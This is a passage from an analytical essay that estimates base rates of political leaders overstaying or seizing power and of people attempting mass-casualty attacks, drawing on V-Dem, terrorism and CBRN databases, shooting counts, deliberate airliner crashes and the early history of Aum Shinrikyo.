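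Several prominent cases fall outside the study's period. China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit in March 2018, with 2,958 of 2,964 members voting in favour, but the study leaves out Xi Jinping because his second term did not end until 2023, when he began a third. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence in El Salvador. President Nayib Bukele's party replaced the supreme court's judges, he won a second consecutive term in 2024 despite a constitutional ban, and the legislature abolished term limits in 2025. Listing only the leaders who succeeded would make overstaying look more common than it is. Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz of Mauritania, for example, stepped aside in 2019 even though members of his party had petitioned for an amendment.

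A count based on term limits also leaves out many leaders. Prime ministers rarely have term limits, so neither Viktor Orbán nor Narendra Modi could appear among the 234. Presidents who lost an election or were removed in a coup before their last term ended are missing too. Including these leaders requires measuring what they did to the institutions around them.

### Measuring gradual backsliding

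The political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that the older methods of undermining democracy (open-ended military coups, self-coups and blatant election-day fraud) had declined since the Cold War. Self-coups, however, have become more frequent in the past decade. The newer methods she described are harder to recognise. Officers who seize power promise to hold elections and restore democracy. Elected leaders weaken the bodies that check them, which Bermeo calls "executive aggrandizement", and tilt elections long before polling day by controlling the media or disqualifying rivals.

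Researchers rely on experts' judgement to identify executive aggrandisement, because no single date or decree marks it. The largest such project is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, at the University of Gothenburg. It asks more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts to rate matters such as how far a government censors the media or whether the legislature investigates the executive. A statistical model adjusts for some experts being harsher than others and combines the answers into indices that run from 0 to 1. The electoral index measures the quality of elections and the freedoms they depend on. The liberal index also covers the courts, the legislature's checks on the executive and the rule of law.

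V-Dem then uses a method called Episodes of Regime Transformation to identify cases from these scores. An episode of *autocratisation* begins when the electoral index falls by more than 0.01 in a year, and it counts once the total fall passes 0.1. A country that loses 0.02 a year has lost only 0.08 after four years, so it is not yet on the list. After six years it has lost 0.12, and V-Dem adds the episode with a start date six years earlier. The figures for recent years can therefore rise later, as slow declines cross the threshold.

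Nord and colleagues count 44 countries in such episodes at the end of 2025, up from 12 in 2005 but down from a peak of 50 in 2021. Of the 44, 28 were democracies when their episodes began, and 15 of those 28 had become autocracies by the end of 2025. Adding these 15 to the 87 democracies V-Dem listed at that time gives about 100 recent democracies. By this rough calculation, a little over a quarter of them were backsliding.

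This is a share of countries and does not translate directly into a share of leaders. Mexico's episode covers two presidents, Andrés Manuel López Obrador and Claudia Sheinbaum. Peru has had seven presidents since its decline began, and the legislature, not the executive, seems to have been responsible. Libya's decline came with a civil war, and those in Burkina Faso and Niger came with military coups. Nord and colleagues also cite 105 autocratisation episodes in 75 countries over roughly the past 25 years. Across 179 countries, that is about 2.3 new episodes per 100 country-years. If leaders stay in office for five years on average, about one in nine would have presided over the start of an episode, and somewhat fewer would have caused one.

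### How often backsliding ends in autocracy

Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, in *Backsliding* (2021), studied sixteen countries where elected governments had weakened democracy, including Hungary, Turkey, Venezuela and the United States. About half became autocracies. In their account, polarisation usually comes first and helps a leader with autocratic ambitions win office. The decisive step is control of the legislature, because a compliant majority can pack the courts and give the executive new powers by lawful votes. Each step is small, so the opposition struggles to agree on when to resist, and it may have lost the means to do so by the time the danger is obvious.

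The V-Dem figures are similar. Of the 28 countries that were democracies when their current decline began, 15 (54 per cent) have become autocracies. That share will probably rise, because eight of the other 13 joined the list only this year or last. The share is higher among completed episodes, with 65 breakdowns and ten survivals in an earlier version of the data. The threshold for inclusion explains some of this. A leader who tries to weaken the courts and fails at once may never move the index by 0.1, so the episodes mostly involve leaders who had already had some success.

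V-Dem's term "autocracy" also covers a wide range of regimes. Most new autocracies are electoral autocracies, which still hold multiparty elections but not fair ones. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, V-Dem's founding director, Staffan Lindberg, thinks the present wave is much slower than those of the twentieth century and typically involves less violence and less consolidated rule. Mexico and Serbia are on the list of democracies that broke down, but neither is the kind of dictatorship that writers on AI risk fear. In ambition, these cases fall between overstaying a term and establishing a dictatorship.

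Some leaders fail after getting quite far. V-Dem calls a decline in democracy that soon gives way to recovery a *U-turn*, and ten were under way in 2025. In five (Botswana, Brazil, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland), the decline stopped before democracy broke down. In Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia, democracy broke down and quickly returned, though Zambia is now declining again. Thailand was an autocracy throughout, and Benin has recovered only slightly.

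In *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and colleagues examined all autocratisation episodes since 1900. They found that 52 per cent were U-turns, in which democratisation soon followed, as were 73 per cent of those in the past 30 years. Most backsliding democracies break down, but many recover within a few years.

Democratic recoveries are good evidence about outcomes but weak evidence of what leaders want. Brazil's recovery began when Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election, and a court has since convicted him of attempting a coup. His failed attempt, like Yoon Suk Yeol's in South Korea, counts toward the share of leaders who want to seize power but not toward the share who succeed.

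### Is backsliding really increasing?

Science News' *Is U.S. democracy in decline?* reports that the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found no global trend towards backsliding when they used measures they considered objective. This is a serious objection to the claim that the number of declining countries rose from 12 to 44. Meng also helped compile the data on term limits.

Little and Meng reasoned that leaders undermine democracy mainly to stay in power, so if leaders everywhere were succeeding, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections. Ruling parties have instead lost at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. If anything, winners' shares of votes and seats have fallen slightly. Attempts to evade term limits show no clear trend between 2000 and 2018. The evidence on the press is mixed. More journalists have been in jail since about 2000, but fewer have been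 killed since about 2008.

They suggested that the experts' standards may have changed. V-Dem's model can correct for an expert who is always harsh, but it assumes that each expert's harshness stays the same over time. If years of headlines about dying democracies made all the experts more pessimistic, every score would fall, and the model could not separate this from a real decline. This would affect the list of episodes because the list includes a country only if its score falls far enough to meet a threshold. A country with a real decline of 0.08 would not count, but if the experts' pessimism lowered its score by another 0.03, the total fall of 0.11 would classify it as an autocratiser.

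V-Dem's researchers replied that the answer depends on how one defines and measures democracy. Elections are only one part of it, and other parts have declined more. Nord and colleagues find freedom of expression worsening in 44 countries and improving in 11, while the quality of elections is worsening in 22 and improving in seven. In the United States, their scores for elections stayed roughly stable in 2025, while the score for the legislature's constraints on the president fell by a third. A measure based only on whether incumbents lose would not detect that decline before the next election, and might not detect it then.

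In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tried to settle the matter by using easily observable features of a political system to predict the scores that experts would give it. The predicted scores do not reflect recent changes in the experts' mood. They also declined, but the decline began later and was milder than in some of the original indices. This seems to me the most persuasive result in the dispute, and it suggests that only part of the reported decline is real.

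*Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, an essay that sides with Little and Meng, argues that disappointed observers mistook the end of democracy's expansion for a decline. It names only five relatively established democracies that backslid or collapsed in the 2010s: Hungary, India, Poland, Thailand and Venezuela. The most pessimistic figures also weight countries by population. V-Dem's liberal index has fallen to its 1978 level when weighted this way, but only to its 1995 level when every country counts equally, and much of the difference comes from a few very populous countries such as India. A base rate for leaders should count each leader once, so the country average is the better guide.

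The dispute affects such a base rate less than its intensity suggests. If Little and Meng are right, the long-run average is the best estimate for the next leader, and the 26 per cent figure for term limits stands because it does not depend on experts' scores. If V-Dem is right, recent years deserve more weight and the estimate should be higher. It should still rise by less than the nearly fourfold increase from 12 to 44, because those figures count episodes in progress. Slow episodes are counted for longer, so the total can grow even if leaders start new ones no more often. Neither side's evidence implies that the share of leaders who overreach is close to zero.

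### Wealth, age and the risk of breakdown

An average over all countries may still be a poor guide to the ones that lead in AI. In *Is democracy in danger?*, Treisman (2021) used statistical models and records going back to the nineteenth century to estimate the chance that a democracy that has lasted until a given year will fail in that year, and how that chance varies with the country's circumstances.

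Richer democracies failed less often. Across four definitions of democracy, Treisman's coefficients imply that doubling income per head cuts the yearly risk of failure by 20 to 35 per cent, and that each extra percentage point of economic growth cuts it by another 6 to 8 per cent. Countries with a longer history of democracy also had a lower risk, and Treisman cites earlier work by Milan Svolik showing that a democracy's prospects improve sharply after about 20 years. The effects of income and a capable state are hard to separate because the two nearly always go together. When Treisman added state capacity, inequality and oil revenue to the models, income no longer had a clear effect.

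The political-science site Good Authority has published estimates of the yearly risk of democratic breakdown in particular countries. The risk in the United States reached almost 1 in 25 in the nineteenth century and had fallen below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. Germany's risk in 1932 was 78 times the 2016 American figure, and Chile's in 1972 was 203 times that figure, which would put them at no more than about 3 and 7 per cent. No democracy had ever failed with a risk as low as the American one in 2016.

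However, the record of rich, old democracies is too short to confirm a figure as low as 1 in 3,000, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The estimate also used Polity, an index that treats any country scoring 6 or more as a democracy. At the end of 2020, Polity's compilers, the Center for Systemic Peace, lowered the United States to 5, then raised it back above the threshold in 2021. Whether the drop reflected a democratic breakdown or harsh scoring, the model had given it a very low probability.

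The estimates also concern democratic breakdown, and a leader can gain a great deal of power without causing it. Treisman considers erosion in the quality of American democracy quite plausible, according to *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, a summary of his work by Stanford's Europe Center. Nord and colleagues report that it has happened. They find that only six countries since 2000 have had a larger one-year fall in the liberal index than the United States had in 2025, five of them after military coups and one after a self-coup. They still classify the United States as an electoral democracy.

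Zhu found no detectable link between a country's income and whether its leader attempted to extend a term. Treisman, who counted successes rather than attempts, found that higher income reduced breakdowns caused by incumbents as well as those caused by coups, though the effect on incumbent-caused breakdowns was clear on only two of his three definitions. Leaders of rich countries may therefore try about as often as others but fail more often. If so, wealth protects a democracy by leaving its leaders without the means to extend their power, and that protection would weaken if AI supplied those means.

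Treisman (2023) is closer to Little and Meng on the global trend, and argued in *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* that the recent rate of deterioration is not historically unusual. Many of the countries that became democratic after the 1970s were poor, and all of them were new to democracy, so one would expect a fair number to fail. He found that incumbents now cause more breakdowns than soldiers do mainly because military coups have become rarer. The number of democracies has also grown greatly since the 1960s, so the yearly count of self-coups would have risen somewhat even if each leader were no more likely to attempt one.

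### The share of leaders who overreach

These sources allow a rough estimate of how many leaders seek power beyond their limits. The self-coup figures are based on the assumption that elected leaders serve five years on average.

| Evidence | Denominator | Share who tried | Rung of the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term-limit evasion (Versteeg and colleagues) | 234 term expiries, 2000–2018 | 23–26% | Low |
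| The same, without the strongest democracies | Roughly half to two-thirds of those expiries | 40–50% | Low |
| Attempts to extend a term (Zhu) | 1,028 periods in office | About 11% | Low to middle |
| Self-coups by elected leaders since 1945 (Chin and Wright) | About 1,060 leaders (5,303 democratic country-years) | About 4% | Middle |
| The same, past decade only | About 180 leaders (some 90 democracies over ten years) | About 8% | Middle |

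A reasonable range is therefore 5 to 25 per cent. The lower end is for leaders who openly break the constitution, and the upper end is for presidents who try to stay past a term limit. The two ends also have different denominators. Many leaders never reach the end of their last permitted term, which is one reason why Zhu's figure for all periods in office is less than half the figure for final terms that expire. Outside the strongest democracies, the share of leaders who meet the less strict threshold could be as high as half.

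None of these figures measures how many leaders would take control of other countries if they could, because no dataset records this. Term-limit evasion is a poor measure of how often leaders turn democracies into dictatorships, because some leaders who evaded limits, such as Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, were already dictators. The 4 to 8 per cent figure for self-coups is the closest of these to a rate of attempted dictatorship, but it leaves out leaders who, like Orbán, concentrated power gradually.

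Leaders are not a random sample of people, partly because they tend to be ambitious and partly because office gives them motives that others lack. A president who has enriched himself or jailed his rivals may face prosecution once he leaves, and his ministers and generals may lose their positions with him. Some leaders probably overstay because they are afraid to leave. Their circumstances explain part of the 26 per cent, so other people might also overstay if they held the same office. Some of these leaders might never have sought power over anyone if they had ordinary jobs.

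## Counts of attacks and attackers that aimed at mass death

The second premise of the historical argument is that few people have tried to kill on a mass scale. Most of the evidence comes from terrorism databases, which record how many people died in each attack. Death tolls are a poor guide to how many people the attackers hoped to kill, and these databases miss many lone killers who had no political cause. Lists of mass shootings and investigations of air crashes are better sources on these killers.

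### Terrorist attacks by death toll

The largest public list of terrorist attacks is the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles from media reports. It covers attacks since 1970 by people and groups other than states. *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2021) sorts 168,003 of these attacks by death toll, leaving out ambiguous cases.

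| People killed | Attacks, 1970–2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85,225 | 50.7% |
| 1–10 | 67,356 | 40.1% |
| 11–50 | 5,791 | 3.4% |
| 51–100 | 405 | 0.24% |
| More than 100 | 149 | 0.09% |
| Unknown | 9,077 | 5.4% |

About one attack in 1,100 killed more than 100 people. There were about three of these a year on average, but they came in clusters. START's *Country Reports on Terrorism* lists 20 in 2014, 14 in 2015, and ten each in 2016 and 2017. If these figures follow the same rules as the overall count, more than a third of the attacks this deadly in half a century happened in those four years, when the Islamic State held large parts of Iraq and Syria.

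Even these 149 attacks overstate how often terrorists have killed indiscriminately, because private citizens and their property were the main target in only 67. Bombings and armed assaults made up 60 per cent of the 149, so most attackers used ordinary weapons.

The GTD's public data stop in 2020. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), which uses a different database, reports 2,944 attacks and 5,582 deaths in 2025, the lowest toll since its records begin in 2007. Only one attack that year killed more than 100 people, compared with five in 2024. The two databases can't be joined into one series. Maryland Today reported about 20,300 deaths in the GTD for 2019, nearly twice the total for the worst year in the index's data. In both databases, though, only about one attack in a thousand, or fewer, appears to kill more than 100 people.

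Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001, in the deadliest terrorist attack on record. In June 2014 the Islamic State murdered perhaps 1,500 or more captured Iraqi recruits at Camp Speicher, and the Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023 killed more than 1,100 people by the Institute's count. All three groups wanted many deaths, but none wanted to kill as many people as possible. The Islamic State chose its victims because they were Shia recruits of an enemy army, and Hamas took about 250 hostages to bargain with.

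Counting groups makes the motive look even rarer, but it is less rare among the few groups with the resources to attempt mass killing, which are the more relevant reference class. The edition of the GTD that ran to 2017 had about 3,500 names for perpetrators, some of them generic labels. On the generous assumption that ten of these groups sought weapons that could kill many thousands of people, the share would be one in 350. However, most of the names belong to small or short-lived organisations, while four groups caused about 70 per cent of all terrorism deaths in 2025. Among the groups with more resources, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State both tried to obtain unconventional weapons.

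### Heavy tails and attacks on the scale of September 11

Most attacks kill a few people or nobody, but the largest kill hundreds of times as many as a typical one. Statisticians call a distribution like this *heavy-tailed*. Extremely deadly attacks are rare, but much more common than they would be if death tolls clustered around an average, as adult heights do.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this property to test whether September 11 was an outlier. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The largest after September 11 was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people. They removed September 11 from the data to keep it from influencing the result, and fitted curves to the attacks that killed at least ten people. They then calculated the chance that 40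 years of such attacks would include at least one with 2,749 deaths, the reported toll in New York.

A power law fitted the data well. On this curve, every tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack about 25 times rarer, and each deadly attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of being as large as September 11. Across 13,274 attacks, that gives a 30 per cent chance of at least one that large. Two other curves fitted about as well and gave 19 and 11 per cent, and a more flexible power law gave 35 per cent. Clauset and Woodard therefore put the chance at 11 to 35 per cent, which is too high to call an attack of that size a freak event.

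The true uncertainty is wider than this range. Modelling different types of weapon separately raised the estimate to 56 per cent. International attacks, in which the attackers and the target come from different countries, made up only 12 per cent of the data but had a much heavier tail. The chance of an international attack that large was 48 per cent.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 19 to 46 per cent if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007, and at 4 to 12 per cent if there were 400. No such attack happened, but this is weak evidence against the forecast because both estimates made that outcome more likely than not.

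The method assumes that the forces behind terrorism stay roughly the same and that one attack's death toll does not affect another's. In *Editorial*, which introduced the work, Paddock (2013) noted that other statisticians had questioned whether attacks are independent and alike. Attackers copy one another, and governments tighten security after a disaster.

These results show that a very deadly attack does not require a special kind of terrorist. If thousands of groups and individuals try to kill dozens of people, a few attacks will probably kill far more. A historical argument that counts only groups that openly sought mass death would miss that part of the risk.

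The curve is much less useful for predicting engineered pandemics. Extending the 30 per cent power law to attacks that kill a million people gives about one such attack every 400,000 years at the historical rate of attacks. That figure mostly reflects how many people bombs, guns and fires can kill. A contagious pathogen keeps killing after the attacker has stopped, so its death tolls need not follow the same curve.

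### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots

START also keeps a database of cases in which non-state actors, mostly with ideological motives, pursued or used CBRN weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, reports 593 events between 1990 and 2024. In 284 of them, or 48 per cent, someone used a weapon or tried to. The rest ended earlier, for example because the plotters gave up or the authorities stopped them. The weapons are known to have killed 546 people, in only 65 of the events. The true toll is probably higher, because the number of people the weapon killed is unknown for 28 attacks.

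Binder does not say how many of the plotters aimed at mass death, but the details suggest that a minority did. Anti-abortion activists carried out 22 of the 284 attacks and animal-rights activists another eight, and neither movement seeks mass death. At least 122 attacks took place during insurgencies. Many were attempts to gain a battlefield advantage, although insurgents also used chemicals against civilians.

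The numbers are smaller still for weapons that might start an epidemic. About 132 events involved a biological agent, but roughly half involved a toxin such as ricin, which does not spread from person to person. That leaves about 65 events in 35 years, or about two a year, and some of those involved agents such as anthrax that are not contagious in practice. Of the 284 attacks, 28 used a biological agent, and every biological attack since 2011 has used a toxin.

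A few groups also account for many of the events. Aum Shinrikyo caused a surge in attacks in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq caused another in 2007, and the Islamic State caused a third between 2014 and 2017. Events of all kinds have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. Data collection ended in June 2024, so the data can't show whether the far more capable AI models released since then have reversed the decline.

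The record shows that few people tried, but some of those who did wanted to kill many people and could not. In the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), Peter Bergen describes how al-Qaeda in Iraq attached chlorine to its bombs in 2006 and 2007. A former CIA officer who worked against the bombers told him that the blasts killed people but the chlorine did not. Bergen also describes three jihadist attempts to make ricin, in Britain in 2003, Germany in 2018 and India in 2025, none of which led to an attack. Binder finds that the people in the database generally had little skill in chemistry or biology. The low death toll is therefore stronger evidence about their abilities than about their intentions.

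### Why most groups hold back

In 1975 Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote that terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. On this view, a group kills enough people to attract attention to its cause but avoids a massacre, which might disgust its supporters, split its members and provoke a government into crushing it. By 2006 Jenkins had come to think that many terrorists wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead, particularly those who believed that God approved of the killing.

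Half of all attacks in the GTD killed nobody, which fits the original thesis fairly well. But that half includes failed attempts to kill, such as bombs that did not explode, as well as attacks that were not meant to kill.

Evidence for the revision is more mixed. The number of deadly attacks rose twentyfold between 1999 and 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but Clauset and Woodard found that the share killing at least ten people stayed at about 8 per cent. At least in those years, deaths rose mainly because groups attacked more often. Jenkins may still be right about particular groups, because a worldwide average can stay the same while some groups become more ruthless and others less.

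Terrorist groups still have reasons for restraint. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, argues that even groups as brutal as the Islamic State would not want a pathogen to kill their supporters. A large biological attack is also difficult and unpredictable, and might damage the group's cause. Terrorists tend to be cautious about new weapons because a failed experiment can expose a whole network. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade.

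Recent events in the Sahel show how political aims can limit killing, by giving jihadists a reason to spare civilians they hope to govern. In Burkina Faso, civilian deaths from terrorism fell by 84 per cent in 2025, even though attacks became deadlier on average. The Institute for Economics & Peace attributes the wider trend to jihadists trying to win over people in territory they had recently captured.

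Better weapons would not remove these restraints, which is a point in favour of the historical argument. A separatist movement that doesn't want to destroy its own people won't want to just because AI has made it easier. But the restraints apply only to groups that have supporters, territory or a future to protect. Byman and Subrahmanian are more worried about cults and nihilists who want mass death for its own sake. The FBI now has a category for "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society and so seek its collapse through indiscriminate violence.

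*The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026), from ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, identified 74 attacks and disrupted plots. According to a summary by WaterISAC, a security network for water companies, nihilistic subcultures motivated more of them than any other identifiable kind of extremism. But attackers linked to the Islamic State caused the most deaths, mainly because one of them drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans.

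### Individuals who try to kill strangers

Lone attackers carried out 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks in Western countries over the past five years, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. Only 57 of the world's 5,582 terrorism deaths in 2025 were in the West, so these attackers caused a small share of the total. Many other lone killers have no political aim, so they don't appear in terrorism databases.

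No database lists everyone who tried to kill as many strangers as possible, but American data on shootings cover part of this group. The Violence Project, a research group, counted 167 public shootings between 1966 and 2019 in which at least four victims died and which were not part of another crime such as a robbery. About a fifth of them happened in the last five years of that period, a rate of nearly seven a year.

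This definition leaves out people who tried to kill many but failed. The FBI's list of "active shooter" incidents includes them, because it covers anyone actively killing or trying to kill people in a populated area. It has 223 incidents from 2020 to 2024, or about 45 a year. But the list is too broad, since some of these attackers set out to kill one colleague or relative and shot other people too.

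START's list of terrorism and targeted violence in the United States gives a still wider count. Nearly half of all perpetrators between 2023 and 2025 intended an attack with four or more victims, according to HSToday's *Report Tracks Nearly 3,000 Terrorism and Targeted Violence Incidents Across U.S*. If each incident had one perpetrator, that would be over 400 people a year. However, someone who plans to attack four people may not want to kill hundreds, and the figure includes people whose plots never became attacks.

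Worldwide figures require more guesswork. The criminologist Adam Lankford counted 292 public mass shooters between 1966 and 2012, of whom 90, or 31 per cent, were in the United States. The economist John Lott disputed this count, finding over a thousand attacks outside the United States in 15 years. Much of the difference arises because Lott included attacks by organised groups, while Lankford tried to count people who acted largely on their own. Lankford's definition is closer to the one needed here, although he probably missed some shootings in countries with little press coverage.

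If the United States still has 31 per cent of such attackers, the two American rates imply about 22 to 145 a year worldwide. Attackers also use knives, vehicles and fire. In 2003, a man killed 192 people by setting fire to a subway train in Daegu, South Korea. Allowing for these attacks, a plausible range is 30 to 300 attackers a year, or between one adult in 200 million and one in 20 million. The upper end includes many attackers who did not want to kill as many people as they could.

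Pilots provide a different kind of evidence. An airline pilot can kill a hundred or more people on almost any working day, without having to build or buy a weapon. Official investigators have attributed at least five fatal airliner crashes since 1982 to a pilot's deliberate actions:

| Flight | Year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines 350 | 1982 | 24 |
| Royal Air Maroc 630 | 1994 | 44 |
| EgyptAir 990 | 1999 | 217 |
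| LAM Mozambique 470 | 2013 | 33 |
| Germanwings 9525 | 2015 | 150 |

Some of these findings are contested. American investigators blamed the EgyptAir crash on the relief first officer, for instance, while Egyptian investigators blamed a mechanical fault. Many people also suspect a pilot in the losses of SilkAir 185 in 1997, Malaysia Airlines 370 in 2014 and China Eastern 5735 in 2022. The total is therefore five to eight crashes in about 40 years.

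If the world had an average of 200,000 airline pilots during this period, or 8 million pilot-years in total, the rate was one deliberate crash per 1 to 1.6 million pilot-years. At the same rate, 100 million people with equally easy means would commit 60 to 100 such acts a year.

There are good reasons not to apply this rate to everyone. The general public might have a higher rate, because airlines and doctors screen pilots and a second pilot may be able to intervene. But most of these pilots seem to have wanted to die, not to kill, so the rate measures willingness to cause many deaths better than it measures a desire for them. Andreas Lubitz, who crashed the Germanwings flight, had a history of depression and had searched online for ways to commit suicide. He was willing to kill 149 other people, but there is little sign that he would have taken extra trouble to kill more. The Japan Airlines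 captain was severely mentally ill, and prosecutors did not charge him.

The overlap with mass shooters is considerable, because nearly 70 per cent of the shooters in the Violence Project's data were suicidal before or during the attack. These counts provide no evidence on whether a suicidal person with a gun or an aircraft would spend months preparing a pathogen instead.

Elected leaders attempted about 1.5 self-coups a year across some 90 democracies in the past decade. An elected leader was therefore at least 300,000 times as likely to attempt a self-coup in a given year as an adult was to attempt an indiscriminate massacre. But there were probably 20 to 200 times as many attempted massacres as attempted self-coups, because there are so many more adults than leaders. Which comparison matters depends on who has the technology. Neither compares equal ambitions, since a self-coup is on the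 middle rung for rulers and many of the shootings are on the lowest rung for killers.

### People who would kill everyone

Far fewer people have said that they want to end humanity. The philosopher Émile Torres, who calls such people *omnicidal*, has sorted those who might try into four broad types:

- Apocalyptic believers think that destroying the world is part of a divine plan, or that they must help to bring it about.
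- Some radical environmentalists think that the rest of nature would be better off without people.
- "Misguided moral actors" reach the same conclusion from an ethical theory. Someone who thinks that only the reduction of suffering matters might decide that a world without life would be best.
- Idiosyncratic actors have personal motives, such as hatred of people in general. Eric Harris, one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that he wanted to kill mankind.

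The typology describes possible motives but does not estimate how common they are. Nearly everyone with a related belief rejects violence. Many religious people expect the world to end without wanting to hasten it, and most radical environmentalists would regard human extinction as a disaster.

Some people who work on pandemic defences nevertheless argue that past attacks are a poor guide to the second and third types. Someone who sincerely believes that extinction would prevent an enormous amount of suffering would have no reason to plant a bomb that killed fifty people, because it would not bring extinction any closer. If a weapon that could kill everyone became available, the same person might spend years working on it in secret. Such people would not appear in a database of attacks until they had the means to carry out their plan. Some of them might also be unusually capable, if these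 views appeal to people who are comfortable following an abstract argument to an extreme conclusion.

This is a coherent explanation of why there might be no record, but the lack of a record can't also count as evidence that such people exist. Critics add that if an extinction-level attack needs a large institution, there may be no omnicidal actors able to carry one out, because large institutions contain many people who want to live. If it needs a small group, there may be a few. Very rare motives would become a serious problem only if a single person could do it on a whim. The critics also think that a focus on extinction distracts from governments and other large organisations, which are far more capable of killing millions of people and might be willing to do so without wanting to kill everyone.

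80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* falls between these views. It accepts that few people seek to use disease as a weapon and that those who do may not want the most harmful pathogen possible. It still considers the combined risk from accidents, recklessness, desperation and unusual malice disturbingly high. Of these four causes, only malice depends on someone wanting to cause mass death.

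### Is the motive rare, or only the means?

Both sides of this dispute accept that biological attacks are rare. David Manheim, who runs an organisation concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that the first thing to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. He answered that most people have no interest in it and are busy with other things. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University pointed out in the same article that people with the skills to make a bioweapon do not necessarily want to use one. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare.

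Amodei, by contrast, attributes the rarity mainly to a lack of skill. On this view, mass shooters are among the people who have the motive but not the means.

The number of biologists is only weakly reassuring, because even a record of no attacks would not show that they are less willing than pilots to cause mass death. Suppose that American universities had awarded 10,000 of these doctorates every year for 25 years. The graduates would have accumulated about 3 million person-years. If none of them had attempted a mass-casualty attack, the rule of thumb used earlier for coups would put the true rate below about one in a million per year. That upper limit is about the same as the rate at which pilots deliberately crash airliners. The evidence is weaker still because most of the biologists could not have made a pandemic pathogen even if they had wanted to.

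There is better evidence against the idea that nearly everyone who wants mass death is unskilled. Bergen and Swati Pandey studied 79 jihadists responsible for five major attacks on Western targets, including September 11. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. This suggests that ambitious terrorist groups could already recruit technically trained people. The study is less relevant to biological weapons, because an engineer may know no microbiology, and it provides no evidence about lone killers.

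The figures for individuals support a limited version of Amodei's claim. Dozens of people a year, and perhaps a few hundred, try to kill strangers, so the basic motive is not confined to a handful of cults. Nobody has measured how many of them would want a thousand or a million deaths. If one in a hundred would, the range of 30 to 300 a year implies between about one such person every three years and three a year. If one in ten thousand would, it implies one every 33 to 333 years. The data on shootings are compatible with either share.

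### Foiled plots, hidden aims and empty threats

Counts of attacks often leave out those that the police prevented. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that the authorities foiled 68 per cent of terrorist plots involving only adults between 2022 and 2025, or about two for every one that went ahead. They foiled 97 per cent of plots involving minors, or about 32 for every one that went ahead. HSToday gives a lower rate of 42.3 per cent for the American list, which covers more kinds of violence. These rates exclude plots that nobody discovered, so the true number of plots is higher.

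Attackers can also kill far fewer people than they intended. Harris and his accomplice at Columbine placed two large propane bombs in the cafeteria, where they might have killed hundreds of students. The bombs failed, and the two then shot and killed 13 people. Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax from the roof of a Tokyo building in 1993, but the strain was harmless and neighbours noticed only a foul smell. A researcher counting deadly attacks at the time would have had no reason to include it. Investigators learned what had happened only after the 1995 subway attack led them to examine the group closely.

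Other errors inflate the counts. Chinese authorities reported 22 CBRN events by a single group in 1998, nearly all the events they reported between 1990 and 2024. An increase that depends so heavily on one government's account of one group is weak evidence of how many people want to use such weapons. As with coup plots, governments may have political reasons to exaggerate, and police informants sometimes encourage plans that a suspect would never have carried out alone.

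Public threats are particularly unreliable. In November 2001 Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. He had also told a Pakistani nuclear scientist that he possessed material for a bomb. Bergen thinks this was almost certainly false and that al-Qaeda had probably bought radioactive waste. The boast is still some evidence of interest, because bin Laden had discussed with the scientist how to build a bomb. But leaders who want to deter an enemy have good reason to threaten mass death even if they don't intend to cause it, and anyone who does intend it has good reason to keep quiet.

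## Case histories of groups and individuals that sought mass death

Attack counts rarely show whether a group killed few people by choice or because it did not know how to kill more. Case histories sometimes do, because courts and scholars have questioned the people involved. The fullest case history is that of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult whose leader ran for parliament before he tried to poison the public. His candidacy blurs the distinction between people who seek power and people who seek mass death.

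### How Aum Shinrikyo turned to mass killing

Shoko Asahara, a partially sighted acupuncturist and yoga teacher, started Aum Shinrikyō in 1984 with fifteen followers. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, which draws heavily on the work of the religion scholar Ian Reader, in 1987 he began to talk about the possible end of the world. At first he thought Aum could prevent the catastrophe by leading enough people to enlightenment.

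Aum Shinrikyo's first killings were meant to protect the group. A follower died during ascetic training in 1988, and the leaders hid the death. A few months later, a member who had helped hide it decided to leave and tell the public, so the group's founder, Shoko Asahara, ordered his murder. In November 1989 followers killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son.

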